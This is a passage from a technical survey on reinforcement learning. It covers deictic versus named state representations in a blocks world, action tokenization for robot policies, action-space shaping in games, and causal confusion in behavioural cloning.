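The named agent learned better than the pointer agents in the smaller world. Finney and colleagues expected the blue block to narrow the gap, since only the named agent had to represent it, but the pointer agents fell further behind. Finney's master's thesis on the same problem, *Exploring Deictic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2003), extended the runs in the smaller world. Every pointer run found a good policy at some point, but the policies were unstable. The named agents seemed to settle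 on the best policy and keep it. In the larger world, the pointer agents did better with three steps of history instead of one, but they still lagged behind the named agents.

A second learning method did not solve their problem. It grew a decision tree, adding a distinction only if it helped to predict reward, so it seemed well suited to picking out the useful parts of the history. But many histories lead to the same state, and the tree could treat them as different. For example, "I looked up from the green block" and "I looked down from the green block, then up, then up again" can describe the same situation. The trees kept growing until they reached the size limit. The named agent made no progress with this method because its tree had to cover so many ways of naming the blocks.

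### The hidden position of the pointer

To test whether exploration was the problem, Finney and colleagues measured how long agents acting entirely at random took to pick up the green block, averaging over 10,000 trials for each arrangement. As they added blue blocks, the pointer agent's time grew far faster than the named agent's.

One possible reason was that the pointer agent needs more steps. The technical report gives its shortest solution as six steps, compared with four for the named agent, while the conference paper describes a more careful nine-step procedure. Finney and colleagues gave the named agent a harder seven-step task, with two red blocks on the green one. The named agent's time grew somewhat faster than before, but still much more slowly than the pointer agent's. They then removed the two actions that used the spare marker, which cut the pointer agent's actions from 12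 to 10 but barely helped.

The result of "pick up" still depended on the focus. A single random exploratory action can move the focus and make the agent lose track of where it is, because the agent observes only what is at the focus, not its location. The same "pick up" may then lift the red block, fail on a covered green block or fail on the table, so what the agent learns about "pick up" mixes these outcomes.

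Finney and colleagues changed the action so that it picked up the top block of whichever stack the focus was on. In the smaller world, a randomly placed focus is on the red block one time in five, and the original "pick up" could lift the red block only then. The new action also lifts it when the focus is on the green block or the table block below, so the chance rises to three in five. The random pointer agent's time to the goal now grew at about the same rate as the named agent's.

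They also made the named agent move its hand over a stack before picking up the top block, expecting this to slow it down. It did not, which suggests that splitting the job into two actions was harmless as long as the second did not depend on a precise, hidden position. The new set of pointer actions also left out the marker actions, and in the technical report's version the focus stayed where it was if there was no block in the chosen direction, whereas before it could drop to a lower stack. Since removing the marker actions alone had made little difference, the change to "pick up" is the most likely reason for the improvement, but the experiment did not test that change separately.

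With the new actions and a neural network, the pointer agents learned about as fast as the named agent in the smaller world and slightly faster in the larger one. This was closer to the original hope, but the new action had part of the solution built in and gave up much of the flexibility that had made the focus attractive. Finney and colleagues noted that Andrew McCallum, who had earlier reported success on this task with a short memory, had used similar actions and found that learning improved much more when a human guided the exploration.

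### Why the agents still missed the best policy

Neither kind of agent generally learned an optimal policy in these runs. The named agent had to learn what to do under every assignment of names, which took a long time. The pointer agents' best policy still depended on where the focus was, which they had to infer from their history. Any exploratory action became part of that history and could make it misleading.

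The new actions helped because they allowed a reasonable policy that needs only the current observation, not the history. The agent looks at the green block and picks up the top block of its stack. If its hand is full, it looks at the table and puts the block down there. This policy is wasteful because "look at the table" sends the focus to one of the three table blocks at random, so one time in three the red block goes back on top of the green one.

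A longer history would not fully solve the problem. Suppose the agent was looking at the table, moved its focus to a red block, and now sees red. Nothing in this sequence shows whether the red block is on the green one. The history would show this only if the agent had looked in the right places, and it has no reason to do so until it has a good policy. But it needs an informative history to learn that policy.

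Finney worked through a simplified case with the original actions to show why good policies did not last. The focus is on the green block and the hand is empty, but the agent cannot tell whether the block is covered. It can try to pick the block up, or look up to check. If there is a red block above, it will see red, and if not, the focus will stay on green. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 2 for success and the same small penalties as before, these are the action values for an agent whose policy is to look up:

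| Action | Green block covered | Green block clear |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | 1.19 | 1.70 |
| Pick up | 0.87 | 2.00 |

The learner cannot distinguish the two columns, so it learns their average, weighted by how often each state occurs. An agent that follows the policy perfectly meets each state once per trial, which makes looking up worth 1.44 and picking up 1.43. If the covered state accounts for less than 48% of the visits, picking up appears better. A little chance variation is enough to cause this, and the agent then keeps grasping at a covered block. The value of picking up in that state falls towards −0.2/(1−0.9) = −2, and the agent goes back to looking up. Whitehead and Ballard's learner on the seven-state chain switched between policies in a similar way.

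Finney also found that the shortest solution was fragile. An agent can go straight to the red block, move it aside, then go to the green block and pick it up, choosing each step mainly by its last action. If an exploratory action interrupts the sequence, the agent can no longer choose the right next step. A policy in which the agent looks up from the green block to check whether it is clear takes two more steps but can recover from an interruption.

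### Matching the actions to the description

The pointer agents did clearly worse than the named agent before the change to "pick up" and as well or slightly better after it, although they received the same kinds of observation both times. Whether a description was good therefore could not be judged from the number of states, because it depended on what the actions did in the states that the description merged.

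There is a formal version of this condition, called an MDP homomorphism. As *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it, a simplification consists of a map σ from states to simpler states and, for each state s, a map α_s from the actions available there to simpler actions. Two state-action pairs, (s, a) and (s′, a′), count as equivalent if

σ(s) = σ(s′) and α_s(a) = α_s′(a′).

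In an exact simplification, equivalent pairs give the same reward and the same chances of reaching each simplified state.

The named blocks allow a simplification of this kind. The map σ would discard the names, and α_s would translate "pick up block 2" into "pick up the red block" whenever block 2 is the red one. Treating the 120 namings as equivalent would reduce the 5,760 states to 48. Discarding the names from the state but not the actions would be useless, because "pick up block 2" would no longer have a definite meaning. The original pointer description also fails the condition, because it treats "pick up while looking at a green block" as a single state-action pair, although the action earns a reward if the block is clear and a penalty if it is covered.

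A later pointing method was more successful because its states and actions were designed together. *Deictic Image Mapping* (Platt, Kohler and Gualtieri, 2018) describes each movement a robot learner could make by whether it would pick or place and by a small image centred on where the hand would go. The state description follows from this and consists of the hand's configuration and the images for recent actions. Every action includes its own target, so the agent has no separate pointer to keep track of. Under broad conditions, the best policy in the simplified problem is also the best in the original.

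On a five-by-five grid, where the task was to put one disk next to another, this learner improved considerably faster than a standard one that chose among absolute positions. But this approach required a very large action set. In a task of aligning two blocks, the hand could pick or place at 841 positions in 16 orientations, which makes 26,912 actions. Platt and colleagues needed several shortcuts to search through them.

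Other researchers have the learner work out both parts itself. The method in *Context-Sensitive Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Actions* (2025) divides the world into regions and determines how precisely the agent needs to specify its movements in each one. For example, a narrow corridor calls for finer control than an open room.

Agents that operate software also get a different set of actions with each form of observation. The benchmark in *Toward Autonomous UI Exploration* (2025) has a structured mode, in which the agent receives a list of interface elements with identifiers and has 11 actions, such as clicking on an identifier. In screen mode, it receives a 1280 × 720 pixel image and has 18 actions, such as clicking at a pair of coordinates. An agent that sees only the image can't use the structured mode's click action, because it has no identifiers to click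 on.

### A sorting game described by square or by piece

*Toward a Metrology for Artificial Intelligence* (Mathew, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two such packages on a sorting game. Nine pieces of various shapes and colours lie on a six-by-six board with a bucket at each corner. The player has to put every piece into a bucket, following a rule that it must discover. The reward is 0 for a move the rule allows and −1 for one it rejects.

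In the position-based version, the input is a set of eight maps of the board, one for each shape and colour, and an action is a choice of square and bucket, which gives 36 × 4 = 144 actions. In the object-based version, the input is a list of pieces, each with its colour, shape and coordinates, and an action is a choice of piece and bucket. With nine pieces, there are 9 × 4 = 36 actions. Both inputs include the whole board and the last six successful moves, so they contain the same information. The program blocks invalid moves, presumably including those from empty squares, in which case both learners choose among the same moves.

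Mathew and colleagues trained transformer networks from scratch on each of 18 rules, five times per rule. For five of these rules, the table shows the median number of games before the average error rate fell below a set threshold.

| Hidden rule | By square | By piece |
|---|---|---|
| Each quarter of the board goes to its nearest bucket | 14 | 33 |
| Remove pieces in reading order | 62 | 74 |
| Each colour has its own bucket | 426 | 17 |
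| Fill the buckets in clockwise order | 3,592 | 53 |
| Remove one piece of each colour in a repeating order | 17,353 | 2,114 |

The position-based learner was faster on the six rules that depended only on location, and the object-based learner was faster on the other twelve. If a rule concerns location, each square has its own correct bucket, and the position-based actions match this directly. For a colour rule, the position-based learner has to learn what to do with a red piece on each square, much as the blocks agent had to learn a rule for each name. The clockwise rule depends on the last bucket used, which is probably harder to read from the history in the position-based version because each bucket is spread over 36 actions.

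Which description leads to faster learning depends partly on the measure. Mathew and colleagues also counted the moves a learner made before its first long run of correct ones. By that count, the faster description changes for four of the 18 rules. The object-based learner learns faster on the two plain reading-order rules, and the position-based learner does so on the rules for taking colours or shapes in a repeating order.

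In another experiment, they trained the networks with pieces only on the white squares of a checkerboard pattern, then tested them with at least one piece on a black square. For most rules, 50–75% of the position-based learner's errors occurred in the test games, against about 49–55% for the object-based learner. The shares were highest for the quarter-of-the-board rules, at 99–100% for the position-based learner and 65% for the object-based learner. In training, the position-based learner never tried an action on a black square, while the object-based learner trained on every row and column, though not in the combinations that identify black squares.

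Nishimoto and Matsubara's *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an advantage for representing objects in a different setting. The agent represents a scene as a set of objects, with a separate unit for its own action, and predicts how they affect one another. The agent learned from less experience than leading alternatives and reached higher final scores on benchmarks with many objects.

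The sorting study used only five runs per rule, and some of the medians exceed 30,000 games although the stated maximum was 10,000. Mathew and colleagues also left the details of the checkerboard test to a later publication. With γ = 0.001, the learners almost ignored later rewards, so the game does not test the delayed effects that caused problems for the pointer agents. The input format also changed along with the actions. The study did not include a learner that received the board maps but chose among pieces, which would help to separate the two effects.

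## Robot actions reduced to a fixed set of codes

The two learners in the sorting game could make the same moves, although the designers described those moves differently. However, a robot that chooses its movements from a fixed set of codes may be unable to make a movement its task requires.

Many robot policies now use codes because they are built on language models. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments. When reinforcement learning trains such a model, each token is an action (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang et al., 2026). But a robot arm needs real numbers, typically seven per time step: three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper. A **vision-language-action model** starts from a network pretrained on images and text, and learns from recorded demonstrations to control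 a robot. If its designers add tokens that stand for movements, the model can keep predicting the next token, and a decoder turns its output into motor commands.

*Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) explains that diffusion and flow policies produce continuous values instead of tokens by refining random numbers into a movement. But tokens let designers reuse a pretrained model without changing its architecture.

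### Three ways to encode a movement

The usual method, binning, treats each coordinate at each time step separately. It rescales the coordinate to between −1 and 1, divides that range into equal bins, usually 256, and uses the bin number as the token. Most policies predict a chunk of future actions at once. A chunk of 32 steps with seven coordinates becomes 32 × 7 = 224 tokens.

At high control rates, these tokens become repetitive. An arm that receives 50 commands a second hardly moves between two of them, so a model can fit the training data well by copying the previous token. In *FAST*, Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) showed this with a small network that had to draw a smooth curve through four points. As they increased the number of time steps per curve from 25 to 800, the error rose steeply until the network just repeated the first value. On real robots, policies with binned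 actions made no progress at folding T-shirts or clearing a table.

Their alternative, FAST, compresses the movement before the model learns from it. It uses the discrete cosine transform, also used in JPEG images, which rewrites a series of numbers as a sum of slow and fast waves. Suppose one coordinate takes the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 over four steps. The orthonormal form of the transform gives the coefficients 0.50, −0.22, 0.00 and −0.02, ordered from slow to fast. FAST multiplies them by 10 and rounds, which leaves 5, −2, 0 and 0. It lists the slow coefficients of all coordinates first, then applies byte-pair encoding, which replaces frequent combinations, such as runs of zeros, with single tokens. Decoding reverses these steps and gives 0.12, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.38, close to the original values. For one second of shirt folding with two arms, FAST needs 53 tokens on average, compared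 with 700 for binning.

Unlike with binning, some FAST token sequences do not correspond to any movement. *OAT* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that each token stands for a variable number of coefficients. If the model's output expands to 223 coefficients instead of 224, the decoder cannot arrange them into 32 steps of seven coordinates. Padding the list could assign later coefficients to the wrong joint, so the safe response is for the robot not to move.

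Liu and colleagues' own method, Ordered Action Tokenization (OAT), learns its codes from demonstrations. An encoder network summarises a 32-step chunk in eight slots of four numbers each. OAT rounds the four numbers in each slot to 8, 5, 5 and 5 permitted levels respectively, so each slot contains one of 8 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 1,000 codes, which together form the **codebook**. A decoder network reconstructs the chunk from the eight codes, and training adjusts both networks so that the reconstruction is close to the original. During training, OAT also hides a random number of codes at the end of the sequence, so the early codes come to describe the overall movement and the later ones add detail.

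### What a code cannot express

A sequence of k tokens from a vocabulary of V codes can take V^k different values, so it carries at most

log₂(V^k) = k · log₂(V) bits.

With Liu and colleagues' settings for LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, the limits for one 32-step chunk are as follows.

| Method | Tokens per chunk | Vocabulary | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bins | 224 | 256 | 1,792 bits |
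| FAST | 44 on average | 1,024 | about 440 bits |
| OAT | 8 | 1,000 | about 80 bits |

Even the largest of these limits rules out some precise movements. Suppose the range from −1 to 1 represents 20 cm of travel, and each token gives a target position. Each bin is then 200/256 ≈ 0.78 mm wide, which is the smallest change of target the policy can command. Targets of 10.2 and 10.9 mm from the centre of the range both fall in the bin from 10.16 to 10.94 mm, and the decoder turns both into the bin's midpoint, 10.55 mm. If a pin has to go in at 10.2 mm on one part and at 10.9 mm on another, with 0.2 mm of play, the robot misses both holes.

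Because both targets have the same code, it would not help to add a sharper camera that could show which part is on the table or a larger network that could calculate the exact target. If codes stand for small displacements instead of target positions, the robot can sometimes get closer to the target by combining several moves and checking the camera between them.

Even a policy that predicts every token correctly executes the decoder's version of the movement, as Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *ActionPiece*. Small errors can also reverse which of two movements is longer. If encoding turns targets of 10.0 and 10.4 mm into 10.3 and 10.1 mm, each is off by only 0.3 mm, but the robot reaches further for the nearer target.

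*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) analyses this mismatch for policies that imitate demonstrations. More demonstrations reduce the estimation error but do not remove the mismatch between demonstrated and executed actions. Whether its effects build up depends partly on the physical system. In a stable system of the kind analysed in the paper, the effect of an error shrinks by a factor η < 1 at each step. If every command is off by at most ε, the deviation is at most Cε/(1−η), where C is a constant of the system. With C = 1, η = 0.9 and the bins' largest error of 0.39 mm, the deviation is at most 3.9 mm, however long the task lasts. In an unstable system, the deviation can keep growing.

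The guarantee also requires a smooth policy, meaning that a small change in the robot's situation only slightly changes the probabilities of its actions. Otherwise, a small deviation could lead the policy to choose a very different action. Learned codes can violate this condition even if their average error is small, whereas bins are less likely to.

In tests on a real arm, Liu and colleagues decoded movements coarsely, using only one or two of OAT's eight codes. The arm often came close to finishing the task but failed at the last precise step, such as placing a ball fully into a cup. In a cup-stacking task, it succeeded in 3 of 20 trials with one code and 16 of 20 with all eight.

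### The Compression Gap study

In *The Compression Gap*, Shiba (2026) argues that a limited codebook can also remove nearly all the benefit of better vision. A vision encoder turns the camera image into a list of numbers, which the policy turns into an action. The action cannot contain more information about the image than the narrowest stage lets through. With continuous actions, Shiba expects that stage to be the vision encoder, so a better encoder should help. With OAT, Shiba expects it to be the 80-bit codebook, so a better encoder should make almost no difference.

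To test this, Shiba compared OAT with Diffusion Policy, which produces continuous actions, on LIBERO-10, a set of ten tasks with 50 demonstrations each. The medium policy network had four layers of width 256, and the large one had six layers of width 384. The weaker vision encoder, ResNet-18, gave the policy 64 numbers, and the stronger one, SigLIP, gave it 1,152. Shiba also trained OAT with two larger codebooks, which raised the limit from 80 bits to 87 and 97 bits.

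| Actions | Policy network | Success with ResNet-18 | Success with SigLIP | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Medium | 36.4% | 57.6% | 21.2 |
| Continuous | Large | 44.0% | 70.0% | 26.0 |
| OAT, 1,000 codes | Medium | 53.8% | 57.4% | 3.6 |
| OAT, 1,000 codes | Large | 48.0% | 58.4% | 10.4 |
| OAT, 1,920 codes | Medium | 42.6% | 57.8% | 15.2 |
| OAT, 4,375 codes | Medium | 54.6% | 58.6% | 4.0 |

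The continuous policies clearly gained more from the stronger encoder. Two other encoders followed the same pattern with the medium network, where the continuous policy's success rate rose to 62.8% with SigLIP 2 and 63.8% with DINOv2, while OAT reached 44.2% and 51.0%.

The results do not show that the codebook caused this difference. If 80 bits had been holding back the policy with SigLIP, a larger codebook should have raised its score. The score went from 57.4% to 57.8% and 58.6%, which is within chance variation, since each figure comes from 500 trials and has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The larger gain at 1,920 codes, Shiba's main causal evidence, arose because the ResNet-18 policy did 11 points worse, not because the SigLIP policy did better, and it mostly disappeared at 4,375 codes. A full codebook should also have left OAT's success unchanged when SigLIP 2 replaced ResNet-18,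 but success fell by almost 10 points.

The dip at 1,920 codes may be due to chance variation in training. Shiba reports the best score reached during training, without repeating runs with different random seeds. Liu and colleagues tested the same codebook sizes on the same benchmark over five seeds, and got 56.3% with 1,000 codes, 54.6% with 1,920 and 46.9% with 4,375. Their score fell most at 4,375 codes, the size at which Shiba's ResNet-18 policy recovered.

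A codebook can be too small. Liu and colleagues' success rate was 29.2% with 240 codes but already 53.5% with 512, so codebook size seems to have stopped being the main limit before 1,000 codes. Lian and colleagues reached 75.2% with OAT on LIBERO's long tasks, which shows that OAT policies are not generally limited to about 58%. However, they used a much larger pretrained model, and their chunks covered 8 steps instead of 32, so the codes had less movement to describe.

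### Codes that are easier to predict

Bins have the most capacity, but they don't produce the best policies. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of code on 40 LIBERO tasks in *Behavior-Aligned Action Tokenization for Robot Policy Learning*. They first encoded and decoded the demonstrations and replayed the resulting movements to measure how much useful detail survived. They then trained a policy to predict each kind of code.

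| Codes | Replayed demonstrations that succeed | Policy success |
|---|---|---|
| Bins | 93.0% | 45.2% |
| FAST | 90.3% | 63.5% |
| Behavior-aligned (BAAT) | 71.5% | 79.0% |
| OAT | 58.5% | 76.5% |

The bins preserved the demonstrations best but led to the worst policy. A policy can outperform the replays because it observes the scene again after every 16 steps and can correct earlier errors, which a replay cannot do.

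BAAT, Dong and colleagues' method, finds chunks with similar movements, even if their speeds differ, and pulls their codes closer together. Without this alignment, 80.5% of the replays and 70.2% of the policy's attempts succeeded. Moderate alignment lowered replay success to 71.5% but raised policy success to 79.0%. As alignment increased further, it removed too much detail, and policy success fell to 57.9% and then to zero. The method also seems to need varied training data. When the policy was trained on the LIBERO-10 tasks alone, BAAT reached 26.0% success, compared with 43.7% for OAT and 66.0% for a continuous diffusion policy.

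The order of the codes matters too. Liu and colleagues trained a version of OAT without hiding the later codes. It had the same eight slots and 1,000 codes, and so the same 80-bit limit, but its success rate on LIBERO fell from 56.3% to 35.2%. They suggest that large codebooks hurt performance for a related reason: spreading the demonstrations over more codes makes the next code harder to predict. Coarse state descriptions have an advantage similar to that of small codebooks when data are scarce.

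Codes can sometimes be better organised without losing detail. Lian and colleagues trained their tokenizer to keep similar movements close together and different ones far apart, both in its internal features and in its choice of codes. Compared with a standard learned codebook, this raised success on LIBERO from 90.9% to 94.8%. The gain was larger on a version of LIBERO with unfamiliar changes, such as a moved camera, where success rose from 60.4% to 68.8%. Across 55 evaluations of different codes, policy success correlated more strongly with how well the codes preserved the ranking of distances between movements (0.68) than with the accuracy of individual movements (0.54). *M2Tok* (2026) attributes a "discretization bottleneck" to a single codebook mixing different kinds of information. It uses several codebooks instead, which allows many more combinations without lengthening the sequence.

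Policies that use discrete codes can perform as well as those that use continuous actions. Pertsch and colleagues trained a FAST policy and a diffusion policy on a large collection of robot data. The FAST policy performed about as well as the diffusion policy, even at folding laundry, and took a fifth of the computing time to train. But it was slower to run, taking about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement, compared with 100 for the diffusion policy.

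### Fewer buttons for game agents

Researchers who trained agents on video games had already found that a smaller action space can help or hurt. *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki, 2020) reports that all the top entrants in competitions based on Doom and Minecraft changed the actions the games provided. Entrants removed buttons, replaced continuous mouse movements with a few fixed turns, or made each combination of buttons a single action. Kanervisto and colleagues tested these changes in several games.

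In Doom, fixed turns worked clearly better than continuous ones. Agents with continuous mouse control learned only the simplest of three tasks. The software may explain part of this difference, because the ranking of continuous control in a simple navigation test changed with the program library. But if a fixed turn is too large, the agent cannot aim precisely, and if it is too small, the agent needs many steps to turn around.

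Removing buttons had mixed results. In Obstacle Tower, a platform game, agents that could move backward learned more slowly, probably because random exploration kept undoing their forward steps. In a StarCraft II task of producing soldiers, removing unnecessary actions considerably raised the final score. Removing actions made no clear difference on average across six Atari games, and in the harder Doom tasks agents did better with more buttons. Kanervisto and colleagues therefore recommend starting with only the necessary actions and adding others once the agent can learn.

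### Actions built from bytes

In all these cases, designers or a separate training stage determined the available actions before the policy began to learn. *The Emergence of Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead has an agent discover through trial and error what kind of action its task accepts. The system, YamRL, generates one byte at a time. A decoder turns the bytes into a value, such as an integer, decimal number or list, which the environment executes or rejects. The agent receives no list of actions and no information about their type, length or range.

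Hou and colleagues trained the same system separately on three tasks. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, using commands coded as integers. In a grid world, a pair of numbers moves the agent. In CartPole, a decimal number sets the force on a cart that has to keep a pole upright. After training, the agents succeeded in 36 of 60 test runs on DoorKey, 50 of 60 on the grid and 29 of 60 on CartPole. Each training run took about 560,000 to 2.6 million attempted actions.

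On the grid, the environment accepted only about 1% of the attempts. Before training, all 256 byte values are equally likely. One of them begins a two-item list, and 160 stand for small integers, so the chance of producing a pair of small integers is 1/256 × (160/256)² ≈ 0.0015, or about one in 650. The agent could still learn because a rejected attempt left it on the same square, where it could try again. A robot in a changing scene might not have time to retry. Hou and colleagues do not establish how many more attempts their method needs than an agent that knows the valid actions from the start.

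The designers still provided the decoder and adjusted its number format so that single bytes cover the integers from −80 to 79. They wrote the checks that accept or reject each value, set a penalty of 0.1 for a rejection, and added rewards for progress in DoorKey and on the grid. They also fixed the action space as all byte sequences up to 64 bytes long and determined the effect of every accepted value. In its successful test runs on the grid, the agent used 2,959 different pairs of numbers, but each pair could only take it to one of the same 64 squares.

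## The driver that learned to brake when the brake light was on

The robot policies in the previous section learned by copying recorded demonstrations, and some failed because their codes were too coarse for the task. A policy that learns this way can also fail when it has all the information it needs, because its input includes something the expert did not use.

**Behavioural cloning** is the simplest way to learn from demonstrations. An expert performs the task while a program records what the expert observed (Xᵗ) and did (Aᵗ) at each time step t. The learner treats each pair as a labelled example and adjusts its policy π until π(Xᵗ) predicts Aᵗ as closely as possible. It needs no reward and takes no actions during training, so its training data don't include the consequences of its own mistakes. Training on rewards exposes a learner to those consequences, but the learner's own habits can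 create other misleading correlations.

### Two cars and a dashboard light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two self-driving cars that clone the same human driver with the same kind of network. Car A receives an image of the windshield and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Car B receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both cars predict the recorded actions well, but only car B drives well on the road. Car A brakes only when the light is already on, so its policy treats an effect of braking as the cause.

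This story is an illustration. The paper reports no test of the two cars, and its experiments use simulated control tasks and video games.

The training error is low because the driver rarely starts or stops braking. Suppose, for illustration, that a camera takes ten frames per second, and in one minute the driver brakes twice, for six seconds each time. The light in each frame shows whether the brake was on in the frame before. The rule "brake if the light is on" is therefore wrong only in the 4 frames out of 600 where the driver starts or stops braking, and right in the other 99.3%. It does equally well on recordings held back for testing, because the same driver made them. Networks also tend to favour cues that are easy to extract, and a light is much easier to spot than a pedestrian.

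On the road, the car's own braking controls the light. The car sets off with the brake and the light both off, so under the learned rule it never brakes. If something else switched the light on, the car would brake and never release the brake.

In the causal graph, an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. The previous observation and action, which de Haan and colleagues write together as Zᵗ = [Xᵗ⁻¹, Aᵗ⁻¹], have arrows to everything in the current observation. The pedestrian is in the road now because they were there a moment ago, and the brake light is on now because the driver was braking a moment ago. The pedestrian has an arrow to the driver's current action, but the light does not. The light still correlates with the action because both depend on the recent past. Zᵗ is therefore the confounder, and the light is what de Haan and colleagues call a nuisance variable.

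In the invented minute, the light is on in 120 frames and the driver is braking in 118 of them. If an engineer switched the light on at random moments, the driver would be braking in only about 20% of them:

P(brake | light on) ≈ 0.98, but P(brake | do(light on)) = 0.2.

De Haan and colleagues call this failure causal misidentification in the published paper, but most later work uses the term from its title, **causal confusion**. They prove that, under mild assumptions, a policy must have identified the true causes of the expert's actions if it correctly predicts those actions under every intervention on the observation.

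Removing information can help because it removes the bad rule. Car B's dashboard is masked, so it has no light to follow. Car A still has every good policy available to it, but the extra input adds a bad one that fits the recordings almost perfectly. Deleting inputs isn't always safe, though. In the two-state problem of Singh and colleagues, the learner needed its last action to tell the states apart.

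### Experiments with the previous action

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea by adding the previous action to the input of five tasks. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, and in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to hop. For these two tasks, the researchers appended the previous action to the list of numbers that describes the state, and gave the comparison policy random noise instead. The other three tasks were the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, where a small symbol on the screen showed the previous action. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning. Both versions of each task used the same demonstrations and network design.

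The policies that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to match the policies that didn't, or never matched them. According to the May 2019 preprint of *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, adding a symbol that showed the previous action lowered the score from 15.0 to −4.0 in Pong, from 39.5 to 30.5 in Enduro and from 80.9 to 24.8 in UpNDown. In Pong, the policy with the symbol predicted held-out expert actions better than the one without it, but played worse.

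The paper also reproduces results from Wang and colleagues, who trained driving policies in the game GTA V. A policy that received the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better than one that did not, but it drove about half as far (145 against 269) and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4, though the collision counts varied widely. Wang and colleagues did not trace the difference to causal confusion, so the results are consistent with that explanation but do not test it. A rival explanation is that the imitator's early errors feed back into its input and lead it into situations the expert never met.

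*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, November 2026) also found that extra information can hurt performance. The method keeps a pretrained robot policy fixed and trains a small network to correct its actions. A human operator takes over when the robot is about to fail, and the network learns to predict the difference between the operator's action and the robot's planned action. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the robot succeeded in 57.5% of attempts without corrections and 95.0% with them. When the correction network also received the planned action as an input, the success rate fell to 40.0%.

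Guo and colleagues explain this with a proof. The small network's target is the operator's action minus the planned action. If the planned action is also an input, the network can copy it with the sign reversed, which cancels the pretrained policy, and the network must then learn the whole task. However, the proof assumes the network can represent any function of its inputs. Under that assumption, the same argument holds without the extra input if the camera images and the robot's position fully determine the planned action. The improvement therefore probably depends on how hard it is for a small network to compute the planned action from images.

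### Searching for the true causes

A designer who does not know which inputs are misleading may not be able to identify them from the recordings alone. A standard test checks whether an input adds information about the expert's action once the previous observation and action are known. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar. The two true causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, and the nuisance variable shared 0.654. Given the previous observation and action, the figures dropped to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, which suggests that none of the three is a cause. The test fails because the past almost completely determines the car's present state, so the present state adds almost no information.

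In their own method, each of n inputs either is or is not a cause, so there are 2ⁿ possible graphs. They write a graph as a list G of ones and zeros and train a single network on randomly chosen graphs. The network receives G along with the inputs, and a zero in G blanks out the corresponding input. After training, each G gives a different policy, and they find the best one in two ways.

The first way is to run the policies. The program picks a graph, plays an episode with that graph's policy and records the return. It then fits a weight to each input, assuming each input adds a fixed amount to the return, and uses these weights to pick later graphs. With 30 inputs, there are about a billion graphs but only 30 weights to estimate.

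The second way is to ask the expert. The program runs a mixture of the policies to collect situations, selects those in which the policies disagree most, and records what the expert would do in each. It then gives more weight to the graphs whose policies match the expert's answers.

Running the policies and asking the expert both identified the true causes on MountainCar and Hopper. Running the policies took tens of episodes, whereas generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains an imitator until its behaviour resembles the demonstrations, needed about 1,500 to do as well on Hopper. Asking the expert took fewer than 20 queries on MountainCar and up to about 140 on Hopper. DAgger, the usual method for learning from expert queries, has the expert label the situations that the imitator reaches and then retrains the imitator. It needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens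 of thousands on Hopper to achieve similar rewards.

In the Atari games, the inputs are pixels, and blanking out single pixels would not separate the ball from the symbol. De Haan and colleagues therefore first trained a network to compress each image into a short list of numbers, each meant to describe a separate aspect of the scene. The preprint gives these scores for the best policies after 1,000 episodes of search:

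| Policy, with compressed images | Pong | Enduro | UpNDown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No symbol | 12.3 | 36.7 | 54.5 |
| Symbol for the previous action | −4.0 | 28.2 | 24.0 |
| Symbol, search over graphs | 11.6 | 32.4 | 66.3 |
| Symbol, dropout | −8.3 | 28.2 | 40.4 |

The search recovered almost all of the loss in Pong and about half of it in Enduro. In UpNDown it beat the policy that never saw the symbol. Dropout, which also hides random inputs during training but uses all of them afterwards, helped only in UpNDown. Compression lowered the score without the symbol from 80.9 to 54.5 in UpNDown. Asking the expert did not work in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues' explanation is that agreement with an expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

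The method also depends on inputs that separate causes from nuisance variables. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the three MountainCar inputs with a fixed rotation, the score after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165.

### What the expert knows and what the wind does

In the dashboard example, the pedestrian is visible and the car only has to ignore the brake light. Other demonstrations involve a **hidden confounder**, a variable missing from the recordings that affects both the expert's actions and the situations that follow. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, distinguish variables the expert can see from noise neither the expert nor the imitator can see. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls the first privileged information and the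 second confounding noise.

*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan et al., 2022) gives an example of privileged information. Human drivers who have heard the weather forecast slow down for ice that they cannot see. A self-driving car without the forecast has to infer the ice from its recent experience, so its policy needs that history as input. But a cloned policy may then treat its own high speed as evidence that there is no ice, because the human drivers drove fast only when they knew there was none. The car chose its speed without that knowledge, so its speed is not evidence about the road.

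Vuorio and colleagues analyse this with a row of five levers, one of which is special. The special lever pays out with probability 3/4 and the others with probability 1/4. The expert knows which lever is special and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the imitator pulls lever 1 at random and gets nothing. A cloned policy treats both the pull and the result as evidence:

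P(lever 1 is special) = (0.6 × ¼) / (0.6 × ¼ + 4 × 0.1 × ¾) = 1/3.

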